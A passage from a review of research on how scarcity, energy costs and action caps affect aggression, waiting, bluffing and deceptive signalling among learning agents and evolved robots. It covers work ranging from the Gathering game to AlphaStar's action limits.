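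Leibo and colleagues also varied the discount factor, which sets how much a learner values later rewards, in both games. At 0.99, an apple 50 steps away counts for 61% of an apple now, and at 0.9 it counts for only 0.5%. Agents that gave more weight to the future fired more in Gathering and hunted alone more often in Wolfpack. In Gathering, this is probably because tagging a rival brings a reward only later, through the apples the agent collects while the rival is away. This is a reason to doubt that budgets will make agents peaceful, since an agent that values later rewards enough to ration a battery also values them enough to learn to remove a rival.

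Each agent learned from a store of its recent steps, and increasing that store from 100,000 steps to a million made agents less aggressive in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because dodging improves more with practice than aiming does. In Wolfpack, the extra experience gave the wolves more chance to learn to coordinate.

Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it has to track the rival to hit it, so attacking is the harder skill. In Wolfpack, the harder skill is hunting together. An experimenter who finds little fighting under scarcity should therefore check whether the agents could learn to fight.

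### Agents that create their own scarcity

The experimenter controls the food supply in Gathering, but *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) makes it depend on how the agents harvest. Twelve agents share a map on which an apple can regrow only if others remain within two squares. The chance of regrowth is 1% a step with one or two apples nearby, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more. If agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there until the next episode. One hit from the beam removes a rival for 25 steps, and firing again uses up only the time it takes to chase and aim.

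Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes apples were plentiful, and agents found no benefit in tagging and stopped doing it. Then they became so good at gathering that they stripped the map of apples about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected fewer than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, agents learned that when very few apples were left, tagging a rival kept it from taking them.

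These early results fit the idea that scarcity increases conflict, but the tagging then spread to situations with more and more apples, while the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Tagged agents cannot eat, so the tagging reduced the number of agents eating and allowed the apples to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

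The agents learned to attack during a food shortage, and their attacks then helped to end it. Once trained, they attacked frequently even though food was plentiful. A study that compares aggression only with the current food supply can therefore miss the role of scarcity or get the relation backwards. Perolat and colleagues did not run the same map at several supply levels, so their evidence for the role of scarcity comes from the order of events.

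After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by tagging than by not tagging, however many of the others tagged, so no agent had an incentive to stop on its own. But the group as a whole did best when seven of the twelve agents did not tag.

In a further experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, where it harvested apples without exhausting them. It collected more than they did from a smaller area, while they stripped most of the rest of the map. In this experiment, the aggression took place where food was plentiful because that food was worth guarding.

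Agents that cannot attack can still harm each other by crowding. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), 640 agents on a ring of 64 patches learned where to move. 448 of them produced a resource that all agents consumed, and the rest only consumed it. Each agent's payoff rose with the resource on its patch and fell with the number of agents there. Producers learned to move towards richer patches and formed clusters. When both types learned at the same rate, total welfare was 1,977, compared with 2,199 when agents moved at random. The benefit from the resource was almost the same in both cases, but the loss from crowding was 576 with learning and 352 with random movement.

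Removing the learned preference for richer neighbouring patches broke up the clusters. Charging agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others recovered much of the lost welfare. Neither the number of agents nor the total production changed with their movements, so learning had made good positions scarce while the resource itself stayed as plentiful as before. (Overcrowding also appears among language-model agents, where Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that the ratio of capacity to population decides whether more sophisticated agents do harm.)

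### Food worth defending

Scarcity can also change the kind of fighting. In *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles* (Turchin and Burtsev, 2006), the agents start with no strategies, only simple senses, a few elementary actions and a small neural network that links the two. According to *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a Panda's Thumb blog post about the study, the world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells whose edges join up. Each cell gets a fixed amount of food at regular intervals, and any number of agents can occupy it.

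Every action except eating drains the agent's internal energy reserve, and the agent can sense how full it is. When an agent divides, its offspring takes half the reserve and a mutated copy of its network. At first, agents can only move towards food, eat and divide. Mutations can link other sensations to other actions, such as attacking a neighbour and stealing its reserve. Unlike in Gathering, an agent therefore needs energy both to keep going and to attack.

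Agents evolved three strategies that game theorists had already described: doves, hawks that entered other cells to steal, and "bourgeois" agents that stayed in their home cell and attacked any agent that entered, but left their neighbours alone. Below a critical food supply per cell, only hawks and doves evolved, because a cell could not support an agent that stayed and bred there. Above that level, the bourgeois strategy came to dominate.

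Turchin and Burtsev also ran a version in which each agent carried a visible inherited marker that let others recognise likely relatives. Cooperative doves left cells that held relatives to avoid competing with them for food. "Ravens" did the same but attacked strangers. "Starlings" lived in groups and attacked intruders together, as real starlings mob a hawk. Ravens could evolve when food was scarce, but starlings could not, because a cell with little food cannot feed a group.

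| Food per cell | Without visible markers | With visible markers |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to support a settled agent or group | Hawks and doves | Ravens possible, starlings impossible |
| Enough to support one | Bourgeois agents come to dominate | Starlings can arise |

Poor cells thus favoured raiding, and rich cells favoured defence. On Perolat and colleagues' map, an agent with a lone beam behaved much like one using the bourgeois strategy. Both findings count against a simple rule that more food means less aggression, because a good territory gives its holder something to defend. They don't establish whether defenders fight more often than raiders. Even if every agent would attack an intruder, fights could be rare because few agents intrude, just as they are rare in a settled dominance hierarchy with many hawks.

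### Hardship without more fighting

Agents in a shrinking arena became peaceful, even though safe space grew severely scarce. Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, trained pairs of agents in a walled room with a safe zone that slowly shrinks to nothing. Agents lose health outside the zone, can restore it with items they find, and can strike each other at close range. Each version of the game ran for 10 million steps.

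In one version, agents got 1 point for every step they were alive, and the episode ended when both were dead. They did not seek each other out, but they almost always struck a rival within reach. In two other versions, the episode ended when only one agent was left, and dead agents lost 1 point per step. These agents learned not to strike a rival within reach.

The ending rule is the likely explanation. An agent that kills its only rival at step 200 stops earning at step 200, while one that leaves its rival alone keeps earning a point a step. Kills stayed close to zero even with a 100-point bonus for killing and a 100-point penalty for dying. Fanti argues that an agent that fights early loses more from reduced survival time than it gains from a kill. Because the zone shrank in every version, Fanti's results provide little evidence about the effect of scarcity itself. They do show that scarcity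 of space is not enough to produce fighting when the rules reward keeping the rival alive. With ten agents instead of two, a single kill would not end the episode, so agents would have much less incentive to avoid fighting.

Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007) argue in *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation* that hardship favours cooperation. They point to alpine plants, which compete less with their neighbours at colder, higher sites, and to human groups, which show more solidarity under threat. They reason that a harsher environment makes an animal's food supply more variable from its own point of view, and that variability favours cooperation. Supply seems more variable because foraging takes more effort, so the animal can ignore more of the small food items and count them as zero.

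Andras and colleagues tested only the second step by simulation. Each agent uses resources from its store to stay alive and dies if it has too few. It interacts with one of its ten nearest neighbours and either cooperates or competes, with payoffs that form a prisoner's dilemma. Chance then raises or lowers the amount it receives. The researchers ran 20 populations at each of three levels of this variability, and the surviving populations were more cooperative at higher levels. They compare cooperation to insurance, since partners who share gains have steadier incomes.

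This is weaker evidence about scarcity than the title suggests. The simulation changed how variable the payoffs were but not the rule for their average. Offspring are born next to their parent, so cooperators often meet relatives, and Andras and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the result. Counting only surviving populations could also have affected the result if uncooperative ones were more likely to die out. "Competing" here means taking the whole gain from a meeting, which is exploitation but not quite an attack.

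Agents may also respond to a shortage by keeping away from rivals. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated prey and predators that learn their movements by reinforcement learning during life and inherit only what they find rewarding. Moving and staying alive both use energy, and an agent dies when it has none left. With less food, the prey evolved a stronger dislike of seeing other prey. These prey cannot attack each other, so the dislike could reflect either avoidance or hostility. Still, the result suggests that studies which give agents only apples to collect and a beam to fire may miss a peaceful way of coping with scarcity, which is to spread out.

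*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of attack under a hard energy budget, and it uses computer programs instead of animal-like agents. It starts with 16,384 random strings of machine code, each 32 bytes long. In every round, each program gets 24 units of energy and meets a partner. Every instruction uses one unit, and the program with more energy is more likely to execute the next one. A program reproduces by copying its code over its partner's. It can also execute a steal instruction, which takes energy from the partner but loses a fifth of it in the transfer.

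Programs that could copy themselves emerged, and stealing stayed rare even though partners met at random and had no memory of each other. Theft drains the pair's shared energy, which slows both programs down and can leave the thief with too little to finish copying itself. In a test without mutations, thieves did worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16. Wasted energy alone doesn't explain why stealing stayed rare, because varying the share of stolen energy that the thief keeps from 25% to 95% made no clear difference to the proportion of thieves.

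Jha and colleagues also made energy harder to get by giving programs free energy only when their reserves were below a threshold. Otherwise, programs had to earn it by solving small addition problems. Because this option was available, programs solved more problems when the threshold was lower. At the lowest threshold, 25% of capacity, stealing rose for a time and then fell as programs learned to solve problems that earned energy for both partners.

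"Cooperation" in this study means only that a program leaves its partner's energy alone. A program that never steals still reproduces by erasing its partner, so every successful program was aggressive. Whether stealing spread also depended on the rules. It spread through much of the population in a variant where programs with more than half their maximum energy got no free supply, each theft took 16 units, and the richer program always ran first.

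### Does aggression peak at intermediate scarcity?

Results from the Gathering game suggest that aggression rises steadily as food runs short, but that may be because shooting carried no penalty. To see what could change if it did, suppose two agents share a patch and each can collect at most 10 apples in 100 steps. An attack takes 10 steps of aiming, during which the attacker collects nothing, and then removes the rival for 100 steps. The gain from attacking is the extra apples the attacker collects while the rival is gone, minus those it misses while aiming.

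| Apples supplied per 100 steps | Each agent's share | One agent alone | Gain if attacking uses no energy | Gain if attacking uses 1 apple's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | −1 | −2 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 10 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

When apples are plentiful, an agent gains nothing by attacking a rival, because the rival takes no apples the agent could have used. The gain from attacking is largest when there are just enough apples for one agent, and it shrinks below that because there is less to win. If attacking uses no energy, the gain stays above zero however scarce the apples are, so an agent that maximises reward should attack at every level of shortage. If attacking uses as much energy as one apple provides, it uses more than it gains when apples are very scarce, so aggression should peak at an intermediate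 level of scarcity.

Fighting still peaks at an intermediate supply when agents need a minimum amount of the resource to survive. Suppose each of two agents needs 2.5 apples per 100 steps to keep running. When the supply is between about 3.7 and 5 apples per 100 steps, both agents shut down if they share, but a successful attacker survives. Below 3.7, even a successful attacker can't cover both its needs and the energy it used to attack.

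Requejo and Camacho's model describes what may happen when food is scarcer than at such a peak. Once scarcity is severe enough for cooperators to survive, the rate of attacks per individual is proportional to the food supply, so halving the supply halves the rate. But the number of attacks per unit of food supplied stays the same.

None of the reinforcement-learning experiments above can confirm or rule out a peak, because none makes attacking use energy while also varying the food supply. Gathering would be easy to adapt so that firing the beam uses energy from the apples an agent has eaten, and the supply ranges from more apples than two agents can collect to almost none. If the calculation above is right, beam use should rise and then fall as apples become scarcer. If it kept rising down to the lowest supply at which agents still had enough energy to fire, that would be good evidence that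 scarcity, rather than the net energy gained by attacking, drives what they learn.

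## When movement costs energy, do competitors wait and deceive instead of attacking?

In the Gathering game, firing the beam used no energy, so agents gained nothing by saving their shots. Evolutionary robotics breeds robot controllers by simulated evolution, and in some of its contests every movement uses energy. Robots in one of these contests learned to wait and sometimes seemed to trick their rivals. But robots in another experiment learned to wait even though moving used no energy.

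### A duel that the fuller robot wins

Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, evolved controllers for two simulated robots that start on opposite sides of a square room 600 units wide, facing away from each other. A robot loses energy in proportion to how far it drives and how sharply it turns, so even turning on the spot uses some. It gains energy by eating any of nine pieces of food laid out in a symmetrical pattern. When the robots come within 20 units of each other, they collide, and the one with more energy wins.

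Each robot has sensors for food, its rival and the wall. It also senses the difference between the two robots' energy levels, so neither can bluff about its reserves, though either can still hide what it is about to do.

The controllers were neural networks from two competing populations of 256. In every generation, each network fought two duels against each of 12 opponents, eight of whom were past champions, for a total of 24 duels. A win earned one point, while a loss or a duel with no winner after 750 steps earned nothing.

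Stanley and Miikkulainen made 33 runs of 500 generations to test whether growing networks evolve better strategies, and found that they did. In 13 runs, mutations could add neurons and connections to networks that started out very simple. In the other 20, the networks could not grow. Energy was part of the game in every run.

### From chasing to waiting

Stanley and Miikkulainen describe how one winning lineage developed in a run they consider typical. At generation 100, its best robot constantly followed the opponent, so it was in a position to collide by chance when it happened to have more energy. But it followed even when it had less energy, and it missed chances to eat.

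By generation 200, the robot stopped moving whenever it had much less energy than its rival. The rival kept driving around, and had often used so much energy by the time it came close that the resting robot could attack. This change came from a stronger response to the energy-difference sensor and required no new neurons.

By generation 267, a new neuron allowed the robot to switch abruptly to an all-out attack, so it no longer had to stay close to its rival and could collect more food. By generation 315, another neuron had improved the robot's timing. It now rested and ate at a distance, and attacked only when it was certain to win.

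Resting works because a rival with more energy can use up its lead by driving over to attack. Suppose driving uses one unit of energy per unit of distance, and a robot that is 100 units of energy behind sits still. If its rival has to drive 130 units to reach it, the rival arrives 30 units of energy behind and loses. Attacking a resting robot works only if the attacker's energy lead is larger than the distance it has to drive. If the robot with less energy runs away instead, both robots use energy at a similar rate and the rival keeps its lead.

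Robots still attacked, because they could score only by colliding with their rivals, but evolution changed when they attacked. Stanley and Miikkulainen did not count attacks, but their description suggests that later robots made fewer attempts and won more of them.

### Was the waiting deceptive?

In another run, a robot from generation 313 competed against one from generation 210. They ate most of the food until their energy levels were about equal and two pieces were left, both far away. The generation 210 robot ate one piece and headed for the other. The generation 313 robot sat still, which left it with less energy for a while. But it was closer to the last piece, got there first, and had more energy when the two met.

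Stanley and Miikkulainen call this behaviour "surprisingly deceptive". It was not specific to one pairing, since the newer robot waited in a similar way against several other opponents, and similar waiting evolved in several other runs.

A strategy is deceptive only if it leads the rival to act on a false expectation, and this one may not have done so. The same endgame appears in the University of Texas at Austin's *NEAT Robot Competitive Coevolution Demo*, a web page of animations from preliminary runs with slightly different rules. According to the page, the newer robot exploited the older one's tendency to collect as much food as possible. If the older robot goes after food regardless of what its rival does, the newer one took advantage of a habit without deception. One could test this by switching off the sensors that detect the newer robot during the wait and checking whether the older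 robot still drives to the same piece of food.

The newer robot's overall advantage was also modest. In 1,000 duels with slightly different food layouts, it won 532 and the older robot won 448.

The standoffs on the same page are a better candidate for deception. When two robots had similar energy levels, they edged towards each other and flinched, which the page describes as an attempt to get the other robot to move more. A flinch uses little energy, and a rival that reacts to it as the start of an attack may use more, which would make the flinch a small bluff.

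### What the energy cost does and doesn't explain

Movement used energy in all 33 runs, so the experiment can't show that this energy use caused the waiting.

Energy's only function in these duels was to decide who won a collision, so saving it was a direct way to win. The robots had no hard budget because they started with enough energy to last the whole contest. In the preliminary runs, a robot's energy could even fall below zero without slowing it down. A real battery limits what a robot can do, but having more charge than an opponent does not automatically win the fight.

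Two further sets of runs would help separate these effects. In one, movement would be free and energy would depend only on food. A rival would lose no energy by driving around, so resting would no longer be a way to catch up. In the other, movement would drain the battery and an empty robot would stop, but something other than energy would decide collisions, such as which robot hit the other from behind. If robots still learned to wait here, the scoring rule could not be the reason.

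### Waiting when movement is free

In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada evolved a predator and a prey on small physical robots that drew their power through cables. Only the predator had a camera, but the prey could drive twice as fast. Both had infrared sensors, which could detect another robot only from about a centimetre away. A trial ended when the predator touched the prey or after about 35 seconds. The predator scored more for an early contact and the prey for a late one.

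The predator tended to "wait for the right moment", even though one might expect that scoring to make it chase the prey constantly. The best predator of generation 13 turned on the spot until the prey was within a certain range, then attacked. In simulations of the same contest, predators that evolved to make contact quickly did not try to keep close to the prey.

The prey learned to wait as well. A prey that drove fast sometimes detected the predator too late to avoid it, so by generation 20 the best prey spun in place and dodged at the last moment. When the predator missed, it made a small circle and attacked again until it hit the prey on a side that had no sensors. But by generation 22 the prey was driving fast along the walls again, and the predator, which had temporarily lost the ability to avoid walls, crashed into them when it missed.

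Movement used no energy in this experiment, and every moment of delay lowered the predator's score, yet the predator still evolved to wait. It probably did so because it was slower than the prey and couldn't catch it by following it. The prey probably stood still because its poor sensors made that safer than using its speed. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada did not test equal speeds or equal sensors, so these explanations are also unproven. But their result shows that robots can learn to wait even when movement uses no energy, so it is risky to attribute the waiting in the duel to the energy that movement used there.

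The designers chose these robots' bodies, but Buason and Ziemke, in *Co-evolving Task-Dependent Visual Morphologies in Predator-Prey Experiments*, let the camera's angle and range evolve together with the controllers to study how constraints influence behaviour. When bodies can evolve, a limit may change a robot's body instead of its tactics. For example, a predator that evolves to see further may have less need to wait.

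### Misleading lights at a crowded food source

Robots have evolved clearer forms of deception when they could send signals. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed groups of ten simulated robots in an arena three metres wide with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for every moment at the food and lost one for every moment at the poison. Robots could also switch on a blue light, which was visible to the others and used no energy.

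At most eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot that revealed the food's location therefore risked losing its place.

The experiment compared four conditions. The ten robots in a group were either genetically identical or unrelated, and evolution selected either the best individuals or the best groups. Each condition had 20 separate runs of 500 generations. In three conditions, helpful signals evolved and robots collected more food than in control runs with the blue lights disabled. For example, when identical robots evolved under group selection, they learned to light up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight.

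Only unrelated robots under individual selection evolved misleading signals. They tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of 20 runs the others were still attracted to the light. Their groups did worse than they would have without lights.

Robots may follow a light that misleads them because the light originally helped them find food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots first switched their blue lights on at random. Since robots gather at food, there was more blue light near it, so following the light led them to food. Once robots followed blue light, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food. Consistent with this account, attraction to the light weakened over the last 200 generations.

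Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, calls a signal deceptive if those who receive it do worse than if they had not perceived it. The unrelated robots' signals meet this definition at the level of whole groups, which did worse with lights than in the runs without them. Mitri cites similar deception about food in animals. Great tits give false alarm calls to scare others away from a crowded food source, and ravens lead rivals to empty food stores.

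The shortage of space around the food gave robots a reason to mislead each other, but it wasn't enough to make them do so, because space was equally short in the three conditions where helpful signals evolved. Floreano and colleagues never varied the amount of space. If there had been room for all ten robots, misleading signals should have been rarer. The robots also had no weapon, so the experiment can't show that they deceived each other instead of attacking.

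If movement used energy, misleading light signals could become either more or less useful to the robots that send them. A robot that followed a false light would waste energy as well as time, which would help its competitors. But it would also gain more by learning to ignore the light, and a misleading signal stops working once robots no longer follow it.

### Hiding the food

A robot can also protect its place at the food by not signalling there. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied unrelated robots under individual selection in the same arena and measured how much information their lights conveyed.

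At every step, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by the amount of blue light. If $p_q$ is the fraction of steps in which the food lay in the quarter with rank $q$, the information in the light is

$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 4}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q .$$

When the light has no connection with the food, each $p_q$ is 0.25 and $I$ is 0. When the food is always in the brightest quarter, $I$ is 1.

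In one set of runs, the robots had to switch their lights on and off at random. Within a few generations, the light was brighter near the food because more robots were there, and the others learned to approach the light. In the other set, the robots' use of their lights could evolve. Information from the light about the food's location rose to 0.12 by generation 16, the value expected if the food lay in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time and equally often in each of the other three. It then fell sharply as robots learned to keep their lights off near the food.

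The robots never evolved to conceal the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. According to Mitri and colleagues, as the lights reveal less about where the food is, other robots respond less to them, so a robot that lights up near the food attracts fewer competitors. Selection against lighting up there then becomes too weak to remove the new mutations that cause it.

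Mitri and colleagues tested this by cutting the mutation rate to a hundredth of its normal value halfway through the experiment. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, but their light revealed about as much about its location as before. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots had become better at finding food, so more of them gathered there and their light still marked the place.

In the duel, too, waiting probably became less useful as rivals adapted. A robot gains by sitting still only while its opponent wastes energy, and the preliminary runs ended with both champions sitting still, so nobody won.

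### Threats that shorten fights

If fighting uses a lot of energy, both sides can gain by finding out in advance who is more likely to give way. In *The Role of Social Control Systems in Conflict Resolution*, Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2003) simulated agents that search for food, use energy to move and stay alive, and reproduce when they have enough. When two agents meet, each decides to fight or retreat. If both fight, both lose energy and decide again, until one of them retreats or dies.

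Every agent has a fixed level of aggression that others can see. "Asocial" agents ignore their opponent's level, while "social" agents become more likely to fight if the opponent is less aggressive than they are and less likely if it is more aggressive. A later paper, *The Role of Signaling Action Tendencies in Conflict Resolution* (Scheutz and Schermerhorn, 2004), gives a rule for this adjustment. For two agents that would fight with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the rule changes these to 73% and 27%, which lowers the chance that both fight in a given round from 24% to 20%. If the agents apply the rule repeatedly, one always fights and the other always retreats.

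In the 2003 simulations, almost twice as many social agents as asocial agents survived when the two types lived together. But a population of only social agents did no better than one of only asocial agents, so reading threats gave agents an advantage over rivals without helping the population as a whole. Scheutz and Schermerhorn suspect that conflicts were too rare in their simulated world for a population-wide benefit to appear.

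Agents that always fought did badly. On their own, they had about a third as many survivors as the other types. Even alongside agents that always retreated, only about three survived on average, probably because they killed each other in long fights. Neither would retreat, so a fight between two of them lasted until one had used up its hard energy budget.

Aggressive agents can still win under an energy limit, even though this result makes the limit look like a strong deterrent. Scheutz, in *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games*, used a similar simulation in which food was worth 800 units, each round of fighting used 50, and running away used 350. Agents that always fought died out against every other type. Scheutz then made them steer away from their own kind while searching for food. With strong enough avoidance, they beat every other type, and only one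 of those types had any survivors, and only in a few runs.

Most of the energy the aggressive agents lost went into fighting each other. When they avoided those fights, they mostly met opponents that gave way. In the Hawk-Dove formula, there are fewer hawks when fights use more energy, but the formula assumes that animals meet at random, and these agents did not. Making fights use more energy may therefore do little to reduce aggression among agents that can recognise which rivals will fight back. The fighting strategies in these simulations were fixed in advance, so it is still unknown whether learning agents would discover how to avoid such rivals.

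### When a bluff replaces a fight

Once agents respond to threats, a weak agent can gain by making a false one. How common false threats become depends on how often rivals challenge them. Suppose a robot is using a charger worth 10 units of energy when a rival arrives. Half the robots at chargers are strong and half are weak. If the rival challenges a strong robot, the rival loses the fight and $F$ units of energy, and the strong robot uses 4 units to win. If the rival challenges a weak robot, the rival gets the charger. The robot at the charger can first make a threat display, which uses 1 unit. If a weak robot displays and the rival still challenges it, the weak robot loses another 5 units.

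Strong robots always display, because this often saves them a fight. If no weak robots did, rivals would never challenge a display, and weak robots would gain by bluffing. Let $x$ be the share of weak robots that bluff. Challenging a display then gains 10 units with weight $x$ and loses $F$ units with weight 1, so it breaks even at

$$x = \frac{F}{10}.$$

Rivals challenge displays just often enough that bluffing gains a bluffer nothing on average. If they challenge with probability $q$, a bluffer gets $10(1-q) - 1 - 5q$ on average, which is zero at $q = 0.6$.

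| Energy the challenger loses to a strong robot | Weak robots that bluff | Displays that are bluffs | Displays challenged | Meetings that end in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 29% | 60% | 30% |
| 8 | 80% | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| 12 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the challenger's loss from 4 to 8 units doubles the number of bluffs but leaves the number of fights unchanged. A challenger loses more against a strong robot, but more of the robots that display are weak, and the two effects cancel out. Fights stop only when the loss exceeds 10 units. Every weak robot then bluffs, and rivals always give way because a challenge is no longer worth the risk.

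Fights would become somewhat rarer if a more draining fight also increased a bluffer's loss when caught. If that loss were 8 units instead of 5, rivals would challenge half of all displays, and 25% of meetings would end in a fight. Making fights more draining can therefore increase deception well before it reduces attacks much, so an experimenter who counted only attacks would miss the change.

An agent that always gives way to the more threatening opponent loses to every opponent that bluffs. Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2004) included agents that lied in their displays about how likely they were to fight. Agents that decided partly by chance could do better against these liars than agents that relied entirely on the displays, since an agent that sometimes fights anyway will catch some of them.

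### What keeps a threat honest

Making displays use more energy does not necessarily stop bluffing. In the charger example, if rivals always give way to a display, a weak robot would bluff unless the display used more than 10 units. But a strong robot can win the fight using 4 units, so it would stop displaying once a display used more than that.

Mitri's thesis reviews the handicap principle, the usual explanation for honest signals in animals. A signal of strength can be honest if it burdens weak animals more than strong ones. Biologists have applied this idea to threats between rivals and to signals that prey use to show predators that a chase would be pointless. Honest signals can also evolve between relatives, as they did among the genetically identical robots, because an animal that helps its relatives helps pass on its own genes.

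A hard budget can make bluffing harder for a robot with little energy than for one with plenty. A display that uses 6 units of energy is impossible for a robot with only 5 left, however much it would gain by bluffing. A soft penalty can't make the bluff impossible. Even without a hard limit, a display can be more dangerous for a nearly empty robot, which may need its last units to reach another charger. But that robot also has more to gain from the charger in front of it, so it may take the risk.

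A display that uses energy reduces the reserves it is meant to advertise. Suppose a fight takes 4 units of energy and a display takes 6. A robot with 8 units can make the display, but then has only 2 left and can't fight. Rivals that can't see its battery can't distinguish it from a robot that started with 20.

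## How do limits on speed, reaction time and force change learned play?

In the simulated ocean world described earlier, halving the damage per attack made attacks rarer. Actuation limits can also cap how fast or how often an agent acts. A cap on the number of actions makes an agent choose between fighting and everything else it could do.

### AlphaStar under different action caps

StarCraft II is a real-time video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained an agent called AlphaStar to play it. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then improved by reinforcement learning against a growing collection of current and past agents. A filter between the agent and the game enforced a hard limit of 22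 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. The agent could not exceed this limit even if doing so would have earned more reward.

Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under seven different caps to find out what the cap did. They used a simplified setup with one map, one match-up (both sides played the Protoss race) and $10^{10}$ training steps. Each rating comes from 11,000 games against a set of test opponents, on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0.

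| Cap relative to the standard one | Actions allowed per 5 seconds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 |

Halving the cap made almost no difference to the agent's rating, while cutting it to a tenth lowered the rating by 395 points. Removing the cap lowered the rating by 148 points. Under the paper's rating formula, the agent with the original cap should win about six games in ten against the uncapped one.

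An uncapped agent can do everything a capped agent can, so its lower rating must come from what it learned. Vinyals and colleagues tentatively suggest that faster agents put more effort into refining "micro-tactics", the detailed control of individual units, than into learning diverse strategies. Micro-tactics matter most in battle. If they are right, a cap on actions shifts learning away from fighting skill and towards planning. But the ratings measure only who wins, so they don't show whether the capped agents attacked less.

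Other explanations fit the numbers. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, point out that a learner that acts less often may find it easier to work out which actions earned the reward. The test opponents may also matter, because they presumably trained under the standard cap and would have been unfamiliar to an agent that had adapted to very fast rivals. AlphaStar's training also penalised it for departing from its imitation of human play, and human games show little about how to use hundreds of extra actions. The large number of games makes each agent's rating precise, but a second training run under the same cap might have produced a different agent, as with the sumo wrestlers.

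Counting the different armies and opening plans that agents use under each cap would test the micro-tactics explanation. If the explanation is right, the faster agents should show less variety. A second test would be to swap the caps after training. If the standard agent improved when its cap was lifted, speed would be useful in itself, and the harm would come from training with it. Longer training would show whether the uncapped agents eventually catch up.

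Anyone counting attacks in these runs would need to consider the stage of training. An earlier version of AlphaStar often used quick, risky attacks at the start of training and later favored strategies such as building a stronger economy. An agent that learns slowly under a tight cap could therefore look aggressive merely because it is at an earlier stage.

### Saving actions for the battle

That earlier version had looser caps, and its speed caused a dispute. In December 2018 it beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that the agent averaged about 280 actions a minute, against MaNa's 390, and reacted with an average delay of 350 milliseconds. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that the agent's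 bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Average action rates don't show when the actions happen. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found from recordings that MaNa's fastest moments in one game came early, when he was switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's came in combat, and it seemed to save much of its action budget for these moments. Human professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, measured over five seconds. In AlphaStar's wins against MaNa, its peaks were always almost 500 or higher, and all of its actions were precise. Korzekwa concludes that this speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

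The caps then in force explain how the agent could save up. They allowed a rate of 600 actions a minute over 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a full minute. That is 50 actions in a 5-second burst, twice the average rate that the one-minute cap permits. An agent could therefore act slowly while little was happening and then use twice its usual rate in a fight. The final version's cap of 22 actions per five seconds removed most of this freedom, because an action left unused in one window does not carry over to the next. (The two counts are not exactly comparable, since the later cap ignores duplicates.)

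A cap over a long period lets an agent save unused allowance for later, and the agent in these games used it to attack. A shorter period leaves less to save, so the cap limits the attack directly. For designers who want to restrain bursts of aggression, the length of the period matters more than the average rate.

The final version also had to move a camera around the map to see details, as human players do, and it trained for 44 days, up from 14 for the earlier version. It played anonymously on the game's public server and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues quote TLO, who had joined the team and co-authored the paper, as saying that its control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman.

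AlphaStar didn't need bursts of rapid actions to reach the top human league. Speed alone isn't enough either, since earlier StarCraft programs could take tens of thousands of actions a minute and none had beaten a professional. But these facts don't settle why MaNa lost, because the final version differed from the one he faced in its training and its view of the map as well as its speed.

### Reaction delays

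An agent may be allowed plenty of actions and still respond late. Firoiu and colleagues studied this in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast fighting game. They queued each action so that it took effect a fixed number of steps after the agent chose it. Each step lasted 50 milliseconds, and they tested delays of up to five steps. As the delay grew, agents learned more slowly and ended with lower scores.

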